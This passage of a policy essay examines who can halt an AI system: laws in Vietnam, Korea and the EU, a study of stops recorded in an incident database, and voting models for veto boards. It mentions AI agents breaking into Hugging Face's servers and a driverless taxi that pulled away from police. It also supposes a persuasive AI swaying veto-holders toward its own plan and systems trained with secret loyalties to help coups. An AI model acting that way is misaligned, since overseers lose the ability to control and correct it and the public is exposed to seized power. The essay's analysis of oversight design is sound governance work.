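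Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, is the most complete national law. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and government agencies may order a suspension. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that the Korean power would work in a real emergency, because it is scattered across the government and no office coordinates it.

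Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, meaning those that could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. It requires a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state", though the Act does not define a safe state. The developer must build the button, and the organisation using the system assigns people to oversee it. No public authority can press the button. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must suspend it if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

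The article's duties for high-risk systems also do not apply yet, because the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Another part of the Act lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, which many systems may share. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

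In the United States, the newest measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the president and executives of six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. It calls for each company to have internal controls, an internal safety team, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the companies have agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors could therefore be in place a month before the standards for the controls they will check.

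The accord is voluntary and, as Perez notes, contains nothing about halting an AI. An auditor who finds a dangerous fault can report it and perhaps refuse to approve the company's controls, but someone else has to stop the model.

| Holder | What it can stop | Authority | Who can overturn it | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's board and managers | Training, release, or access to Claude | Ownership and company policy | Nobody, unless a court or government intervenes | Delayed its own training twice in early 2026 |
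| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Nothing directly, but it can replace most directors | Its special share | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading | Appointments only |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Release of a model | The Foundation's rules and agreements with two states | The Foundation's board could change its membership | None made public |
| US Commerce Department | Foreigners' access, and in practice everyone's | Export controls | Courts or Congress | June 2026 |
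| Pentagon | Use of Claude in government work | Supply-chain laws | Courts | Upheld under one law, rejected under another |
| Organisations using high-risk AI in the EU | The system they use | Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act | The Act does not give anyone a specific power to do so | The duties do not yet apply |
| European Commission | Availability of a general-purpose model in the EU | Article 93 of the AI Act | EU courts | None known |

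### How often anyone stops a harmful AI

Laws and charters show who could stop an AI, but not how often anyone does. To find out, Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. In May 2026 it held 1,480 incidents, the earliest from 2003. He used 80 to develop his coding rules, and two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently classified the other 1,400.

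For each incident, the models judged whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez resolved their disagreements under rules he had registered in advance, and decided some of the hardest cases himself. He dropped 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental, which left 1,213. In 972 of these, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, the stops came from these sources:

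| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency or executive | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016 after it began producing racist messages. US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes. The built-in "kill switch" that dominates public discussion was the least common way to stop a system.

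Perez found that in 340 of the 972 cases where the system was not stopped, somebody could have stopped it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but nobody had the means or the authority. The gap was legal or institutional in 506 of these cases and technical in 126. His example of a legal gap is COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. American courts kept using it for years after researchers had documented its errors and racial skew, because no institution was responsible for suspending it.

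We can't infer from the 80% figure that people fail to stop four-fifths of dangerous AI systems, because the database collects things that went wrong, and a stop that prevented harm is less likely to make the news. Perez also did not count withdrawals made after the harm was over. In 2016, a security robot knocked down a small child in a California shopping mall. The mall took its robots off patrol within days, but Perez counted the incident as having no stop.

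Perez's split between legal and technical gaps is less reliable. The two models agreed in about 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed the answer in five. He also chose to treat deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem, though no reliable technology exists to screen it in advance.

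That choice could matter a great deal, because the headline finding depends on one category. Of the 506 legal gaps, 236 involved harm through information. If all 236 counted as technical instead, the legal share of the 632 cases would fall from 80% to 43%. This is an extreme reclassification, since many of the 236 may not be about deepfakes.

The results for agents are more relevant to a value-aggregating AI because agents act on the world. People stopped agents in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for systems with little or no autonomy. In 35 incidents, a way to stop the agent was possible but absent, and in 30 of these the missing element was technical. Most of those agents were vehicles and robots, and a legal right to stop them would have helped little without a way to detect the danger and act in time.

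Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that seemed to resist being stopped. In one, a driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer in San Francisco in 2022. The low count is weak reassurance about current systems, because half the incidents date from 2024 or earlier and the collection ends before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### What improvised vetoes do well and badly

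The June order, the revolt at OpenAI and the defence of Hugging Face each stopped something without a procedure designed for the purpose. In each case the power went to whoever happened to have leverage. The Commerce Department controlled exports, OpenAI's employees could leave for Microsoft, and Hugging Face controlled its own servers. Nobody had chosen them for their judgement about AI.

Improvisation can be fast. The government acted against Fable three days after its release, although Congress had given no agency the power to halt a running AI. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced that July, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to stop running a model after certain incidents, but Congress has not passed it. If the danger in June was as serious as the government thought, waiting for a statute would have been a poor response.

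A legal power created for another purpose rarely fits the problem. Export controls distinguish foreigners from Americans, but nationality has little to do with whether somebody can bypass a model's safeguards. An American could have used the same method, and a foreign hospital using Fable for ordinary paperwork lost access along with everyone else. A rule written for stopping AI systems could have let the government suspend only the risky functions, or only the users it had reason to suspect.

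It is also hard to learn from such a veto, because nobody outside the government has the evidence to say whether this order was a harm prevented or a false stop, in the terms of the earlier model. Losing Fable for 19 days was minor by comparison if criminals were about to use the bypass for a serious attack. But if other public models were just as useful to them, as Anthropic argued, the order prevented little and caused the company and its customers a lot of trouble. Officials who face the next case will have no agreed record to consult.

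The June order was tolerable partly because people could do without Fable for a few weeks, since they still had older models and other companies' products. A city whose budget staff had retired after ten years of relying on an AI would have no such fallback, and an order to shut the AI down within 90 minutes could do more harm than the fault that prompted it.

A prepared veto-holder would know which functions to stop first, who would take over the payments, and what evidence would justify restarting the AI. Perez found no instrument in force that specifies the order for shutting down the parts of an agentic system. The closest thing to a rule about evidence comes from China, where a company that suspends a human-like chatbot service because of a major security threat must keep the relevant records. Without such records, the city would have to decide whether to restart its AI with no way to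 find out what had gone wrong.

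## Should one person, a board or several bodies hold the veto?

A city setting up a budget AI can choose who holds the veto in advance, instead of leaving it to whoever has leverage. The mayor in the earlier model stopped 80% of harmful plans and 10% of good ones. Five people who are each as accurate as the mayor could do much better or much worse than the mayor, depending on how many must object to block a plan.

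### Five members and the votes they need

Suppose each of five board members objects to 80% of harmful plans and 10% of good ones, and they make their mistakes independently. If one objection is enough for a veto, only about one in 3,000 harmful plans gets through, because all five members have to miss it. But the board also vetoes 41% of good plans, because at least one member objects.

The last two columns of the table give the expected loss per plan. As before, 2% of plans are harmful, and each harmful plan costs the city $100 million.

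| Objections needed | Harmful plans stopped | Good plans stopped | Loss if a false stop costs $1 million | Loss if a false stop costs $30 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mayor alone | 80% | 10% | $0.50 million | $3.34 million |
| 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 41% | $0.40 million | $12.04 million |
| 2 of 5 | 99.3% | 8.1% | $0.09 million | $2.41 million |
| 3 of 5 | 94.2% | 0.9% | $0.12 million | $0.37 million |
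| 4 of 5 | 73.7% | 0.05% | $0.53 million | $0.54 million |
| 5 of 5 | 32.8% | 0.001% | $1.34 million | $1.34 million |

A board that needs three objections to veto a plan lets through fewer harmful plans than the mayor and makes fewer false stops. Letting any one member veto is the best of these rules only if a harmful plan is more than about 2,500 times as bad as a false stop. The difference could be that large for a launch that might kill everyone, but not for a bus budget.

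The number of objections needed for a veto also determines how many of the five members a company must bribe. If one objection is enough, the company must bribe all five to get a harmful plan approved, but only one to block a plan, as Poland's neighbours did in the Sejm. If all five must object, bribing one member is enough to get a harmful plan approved. If three must object, the company must bribe three members either to get a harmful plan approved or to block a plan.

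### When all five make the same mistake

A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 explains the board's advantage. If voters are each right more than half the time and err independently, a majority is right more often than any one of them, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) calls independence perhaps the theorem's most difficult assumption to relax, because many voters may be responding to the same message.

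Suppose all five members read the same summary of each plan, and 15% of the time the summary leaves out the harmful clause, so none of them can object to it. When the summary includes the clause, each member notices it about 94% of the time, so each still catches 80% of harmful plans overall. But a rule that lets one objection block a plan now stops only 85% of harmful plans instead of 99.97%, and a rule that requires three votes also stops about 85%. Adding fifty members who read the same summary would barely raise either figure. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) describes an extreme case in which the majority is right with the same probability however many people vote.

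Members may also follow somebody they trust. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) models each voter as copying an opinion leader with a set probability and otherwise voting independently. If the leader is as accurate as the members and each member copies the leader half the time, the three-vote rule stops 85.7% of harmful plans and 6% of good ones. If they always copy, the five members do exactly as well as the leader alone.

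A persuasive AI arguing for its own plan would be a worse leader, because it would recommend approval every time. If it persuades each member separately half the time, each catches only 40% of harmful plans, and the three-vote rule stops 32%. A one-vote rule would still stop 92%, because at least one member would usually object. But if a single argument convinces all five members half the time and none of them otherwise, even the one-vote rule stops only half. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that an AI that adds up everyone's welfare may be only weakly deterred from influencing a few veto-holders, because their welfare makes up so little of the total.

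A city can restore some independence by giving members different evidence. One could inspect the survey data, another could test the software, and a third could read the plan without the AI's explanation. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) lists deliberation, shared sources and strategic voting among the causes of correlated votes. That is a reason for members to record a vote before they talk. They should still talk afterwards, because under a three-vote rule a member who alone has found the harmful clause can't stop the plan without telling the others. This arrangement slows decisions and leaves each member knowing less about the plan as a whole.

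Separate evidence is also the best reason for having more than one body. Suppose the city sets up two five-member boards, either of which can veto a plan by three votes. Each board reads a summary by a different writer, and each writer misses the harmful clause 15% of the time. If the writers' omissions are independent, the two boards together stop about 97.7% of harmful plans. A single board of ten reading one summary can stop at most 85%. If all ten people made independent mistakes, splitting them up would not help, and a single board of ten that needed four objections would do slightly better.

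### Six possible holders

The figures so far are calculated as if every member were equally able and honest. Real candidates differ in the mistakes they are likely to make, how someone might gain control of them, and who can hold them accountable.

| Holder | Likely error | Easiest route to capture | Who can hold it to account |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | A personal blind spot | Bribe or threaten that person | Voters, if they elected the holder |
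| Expert board | An assumption common in the field | Offer members jobs or research money | Whoever appoints the members |
| Panel drawn by lot | A missed technical fault | Control the briefing | Almost nobody once the panel disbands |
| Developer | Too much faith in its own product | It already profits from approval | Owners, regulators and courts |
| National government | Putting the nation's advantage first | Win or seize office | Its own voters and courts, but not foreigners |
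| Several states, each with a veto | Blocking too much | Win over one state to block, or all of them to approve | Each state's own public |

One person can act within minutes and cannot blame a colleague afterwards. If a river is about to flood, speed matters more than a small gain in accuracy. But one person can fall ill. In October 1919 a stroke left the US president, Woodrow Wilson, unable to do most of his work, and his wife and doctor concealed how ill he was. Later that month Congress received a veto of the law enforcing Prohibition in his name. Historians generally think his secretary, Joseph Tumulty, wrote the message. Congress overrode the veto, but the episode shows that when a lone holder cannot act, people close to them may quietly act in their place.

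### Experts and ordinary residents

Experts are more likely to find a fault in the software, but they may have learned the same assumptions at the same universities. *More, better or different?* (2024) compares groups whose members have the same average ability. Five members who each recognise 80% of harmful plans would stop 94.2% of them under the three-vote rule. If three members recognised every harmful plan and two recognised half, the average would still be 80%, but the group would stop them all. Training a few members very well could therefore help more than adding seats, if the city can tell which members have become good at the job.

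In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) propose veto bodies that could block military and surveillance uses of AI research. They would give people from surveilled communities as much decision-making power as technical experts, mainly for reasons of justice, but also because they think these people know about harms that outsiders miss. In the five-member model, such members would be valuable even if they were no more accurate than the experts, because they would make different mistakes.

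Sharing a decision can also leave nobody feeling responsible for it. Sahoo and colleagues illustrate this with a formula in which each extra person in a chain of decisions reduces responsibility, so that a chain of five retains 16% of what one person would bear. They chose the formula's parameters rather than estimating them from data. They also assume that a binding veto restores responsibility completely, which seems doubtful when five people hold the veto and each can say they expected someone else to object.

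A city could draw a new panel by lot for each plan. Neither a briber nor the AI would then know the members in advance, but no panel would serve long enough to learn from its mistakes.

Under Condorcet's theorem, a panel that decides by majority is less reliable than a single member if its members are usually wrong. If each resident would notice only 40% of harmful plans, a panel of five that needed three objections would stop 32%, compared with 40% for one resident acting alone. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* warns against relying on the theorem without evidence that the voters are competent.

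Random panels also suit some voting rules much better than others. Suppose 20% of residents would reject any plan that spent money on prisoners. About 67% of five-member panels would include at least one of these residents, but only 6% would include at least three. A city that let any one panellist veto a plan would in effect give this minority control over most spending on prisoners.

### The developer and AI-enabled coups

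The developer knows the AI best and can usually stop it fastest. But the developer also wants the product to succeed, and its staff might want to use the AI for their own ends.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power. Past coups needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse, but an AI that does their jobs removes that obstacle. Davidson and his co-authors describe three dangers: AI workers that obey the head of a company or a state, secret loyalties trained into a system other people trust, and exclusive access to the most powerful abilities for a few people. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) sketches one way this might happen, in which an AI company executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's next model and begin using it, without oversight,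 to gather power.

A veto held only by the developer gives no protection if the developer is misusing the AI, because no one else can stop it. Giving the veto to the mayor helps unless the mayor is behind the misuse. A budget AI secretly loyal to the mayor would never propose anything the mayor disliked, so the veto would go unused, and residents might take that as a sign that all was well.

Dishonest mayors could also use an ordinary veto to protect themselves. If the AI proposed funding an investigation into a mayor's land deals, the mayor could veto it. A city should therefore let someone else decide whenever a plan affects the veto holder personally.

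These dangers strengthen the case for several veto-holders who do not work for one another. When thousands of clerks and soldiers carried out a government's orders, each had a small power to refuse. If an AI replaces them, the formal veto may be one of the few points where another person still has to agree. Davidson and his co-authors also want audits that look for secret loyalties and rules that forbid AI systems to help with coups. Reading a budget will not reveal whom the AI serves, so a veto-holder would need those audits too.

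### A government's finger on the switch

A national government can send police to a data centre to enforce a veto, and courts can review its actions. A developer or a citizens' panel has to ask somebody else to enforce its refusal. A national government could plausibly hold the final veto over an AI that handles a city's budget, but this is much harder to justify for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which would act for all of humanity. If the US government held that veto, for example, only Americans, about 4% of the world's population, could vote out the president responsible for it.

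Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list research questions about an "Off Switch", their term for the technology, laws and institutions needed to halt dangerous AI work worldwide. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that thinks such a halt will probably be necessary. They ask which authority should control the switch, what its chain of command should be, and how many false alarms are acceptable for each real danger it catches. They also ask how to prevent its use by people attempting a power grab, or by a misaligned AI trying to shut down other systems.

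Barnett and Scher leave most of these questions open but favour shared control. They judge the risk of locking in a bad regime to be high if the United States races to control AI worldwide, and moderate if countries build the switch together under a treaty that binds them equally.

They also suggest that the switch could have several levels, which would help with false alarms. On a five-member board, one member might be able to pause the AI for two days, while a longer stop would take three votes. A mistaken two-day pause would do little harm, so the city could tolerate the 41% false-stop rate that comes with letting any member act.

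### Five states with a veto each

The United Nations Security Council is the best-known body in which several states each hold a veto. A resolution on a matter of substance needs votes from nine of the 15 members and fails if any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against it.

Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) explains why the founders accepted this in 1945. In the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, any member of the council could block action, and the League had also struggled without the United States. Giving the veto only to the strongest countries kept them in the organisation and prevented the others from voting them into a war. When smaller states objected, the American senator Tom Connally told them that defeating the veto would also mean tearing up the Charter, and then tore up his own copy.

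By 7 April 2026, the UN Security Council's five permanent members had cast 320 vetoes, which blocked 265 proposals, according to *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026). The Soviet Union and Russia cast 156 of these, the United States 94, Britain 30, China 22 and France 18. Britain and France have not cast any since 1989. The United States has most often vetoed decisions it considered harmful to Israel's interests, and Russia has vetoed 18 drafts on Syria's civil war since 2011. The totals can't show how many vetoes prevented harm, because governments disagree about which proposals were good. They also leave out drafts that nobody put to a vote because a veto was certain.

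In September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an American draft that would have extended UN monitoring of sanctions on Iran, although it received 11 votes in favour and two abstentions (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*). Six weeks later Russia alone blocked an American draft on Western Sahara, the day before the UN mission's mandate there was due to run out (The Rio Times, 2026, *Russia Vetoes US Sahara Draft Backed by 11*).

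Russia's veto is closing the UN mission in Western Sahara after 35 years, although Russia had not asked for it to close. Gaston explains in *Beyond the Veto* that Russia objected to wording that made Morocco's plan for the territory the only basis for negotiations, and that Russia's own draft would have renewed the existing mandate. The veto ended the mission because the Security Council had no arrangement to keep it running while members argued. A board with a veto over an AI could likewise shut down a service that every member wanted to keep.

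What happens when a body can't agree matters even more for an AI off switch. Barnett and Scher list the Security Council among the authorities that might control one. If stopping an AI required a Council resolution, any of the five permanent members could veto it and keep the AI running, whereas if the AI needed the Council's permission to start, any of them could prevent the launch.

### Making states explain their vetoes

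In April 2022, two months after Russia invaded Ukraine, the UN General Assembly adopted a rule that it must meet to debate any Security Council veto within ten working days, unless it is already meeting in an emergency session on the same situation. The Assembly includes all UN member states, and none can veto its decisions. The state that cast the Security Council veto may speak first but does not have to explain itself. Security Council Report found in March 2026 that every such state had chosen to speak.

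*The Veto Initiative* (United Nations University, 2024, updated August 2026) counts 20 occasions since the rule began on which a permanent member used a veto. The Assembly held 14 debates under the rule and took up the other six cases in emergency sessions. None of the 14 debates produced a resolution. Any resolution would have been only a recommendation, because the Assembly's views on peace and security do not bind states (Gaston, 2026, *General Assembly Engagement on Peace and Security in the 80th Session*).

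The rule has not obviously discouraged vetoes either. In 2024 the permanent members blocked seven draft resolutions, the most since 1986, though there might have been more without the rule. In October 2026, when the Assembly debated the veto over Iran, its president said the procedure "cannot substitute for effective Security Council action", according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). A public debate is likely to affect an elected mayor more than it affects Russia, because voters can remove the mayor.

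No permanent member of the UN Security Council can lose its veto without its consent, because amending the UN Charter requires ratification by two-thirds of the UN's members, including all five permanent ones. Voluntary limits have not been accepted by the permanent members that still use their vetoes. Security Council Report says 130 countries have promised not to vote against credible drafts to prevent or end atrocities, but the only permanent members among them are Britain and France, which had already stopped using their vetoes.

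The Charter does require a state that is a party to a dispute to abstain from certain votes on settling it peacefully, so that it doesn't judge its own case. Some countries circulated a draft resolution encouraging states to follow this rule more closely, but Gaston found that nobody had formally introduced it by the end of the Assembly's 2025–26 session. A conflict-of-interest rule for a veto over an AI would need an outsider to enforce it.

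Powerful states could still interfere with the AI if they had no formal veto. Barnett and Scher describe a world in which great powers restrain each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. A country that can destroy a data centre already has a crude veto, and a formal one would at least let it refuse without an attack. But if five states each held a veto and independently blocked only 10% of good outputs, together they would block 41%.

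### Choosing and replacing the holders

If the mayor appoints all five members of the city's board, they are likely to share the mayor's views. The city could instead let the mayor, the council, a court and a university each choose one member, and draw the fifth by lot. This makes the board harder to capture, but it gives more people the chance to leave a seat empty. Under the three-vote rule, one vacancy cuts the share of harmful plans that the board stops from 94.2% to 81.9%, and two vacancies cut it to 51.2%. Someone who wants to weaken the veto therefore only has to delay appointments. Giving each member a deputy who takes over automatically would prevent that, but the city would then have to train and protect ten people instead of five.

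Fixed terms protect members from dismissal after an unpopular decision. If members serve five years and one leaves each year, whoever fills the seats can replace a majority in three years. With ten-year terms and a vacancy every two years, a mayor who serves four years will usually fill only two seats. But a poor member then stays for up to a decade, and members' knowledge of AI may be out of date long before they leave. Barring reappointment removes the temptation to please whoever could reappoint them, but the board loses its most experienced people. Banning members from working for AI companies afterwards would reduce one form of bribery but make experts harder to recruit.

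There has to be a way to remove a member, since one may take a bribe or stop attending. If removal is too easy, the people running the AI can campaign to remove anyone who objects. The council might need a two-thirds vote and a court's finding of misconduct or incapacity to remove someone. That could take months, during which a corrupt member could do a great deal of harm. Suspending the member during the case would limit the harm, but it would also let an accuser take away a vote just before an important decision. To reduce the incentive to make accusations for that purpose, the city could delay the disputed plan until a replacement had voted.

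Appeals against vetoes rescue some good plans but also let some harmful ones through. If a second board with the same accuracy had to confirm every veto, and the two boards made independent mistakes, they would stop 88.7% of harmful plans instead of 94.2%, but would block about one good plan in 14,000 instead of one in 117. That trade-off makes sense for a bus budget but not for an irreversible launch. People who think the board has wrongly approved a plan should also be able to appeal, but their appeal is useless unless the plan waits for the result.

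Public voting records help residents learn which members are careful and make it harder for members to avoid responsibility for the group's decisions. They also let a briber check that a member has voted as agreed, which a secret ballot prevents. A city could publish each member's vote after a few years, but voters would then be judging people who had already left. Sahoo and colleagues propose protecting members from retaliation, and members who vote against a powerful company need that protection more if their votes are public.

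The veto also needs a succession rule. Since 1967 the US Constitution has let the vice president and a majority of the cabinet declare a president unable to serve. The vice president then takes over at once, and Congress decides the matter if the president contests the declaration. This procedure would have helped after Woodrow Wilson's stroke in 1919, but any such rule gives rivals a way to displace a healthy veto holder. A known successor also gives an attacker a reason to remove the current holder. Drawing the successor by lot from a trained group would reduce that incentive, but might produce someone less able.

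Terms and removal matter little for a Last Judge, who decides only once. The appointment matters far more, because voters cannot correct a bad choice later. If the Judge dies halfway through studying the prediction, a successor would have to start again, since the first Judge's notes could pass on mistakes. The AI should stay off until the successor is ready. A city that already depends on its budget AI needs a different rule, because ambulance drivers still have to be paid while the board's seats are empty.
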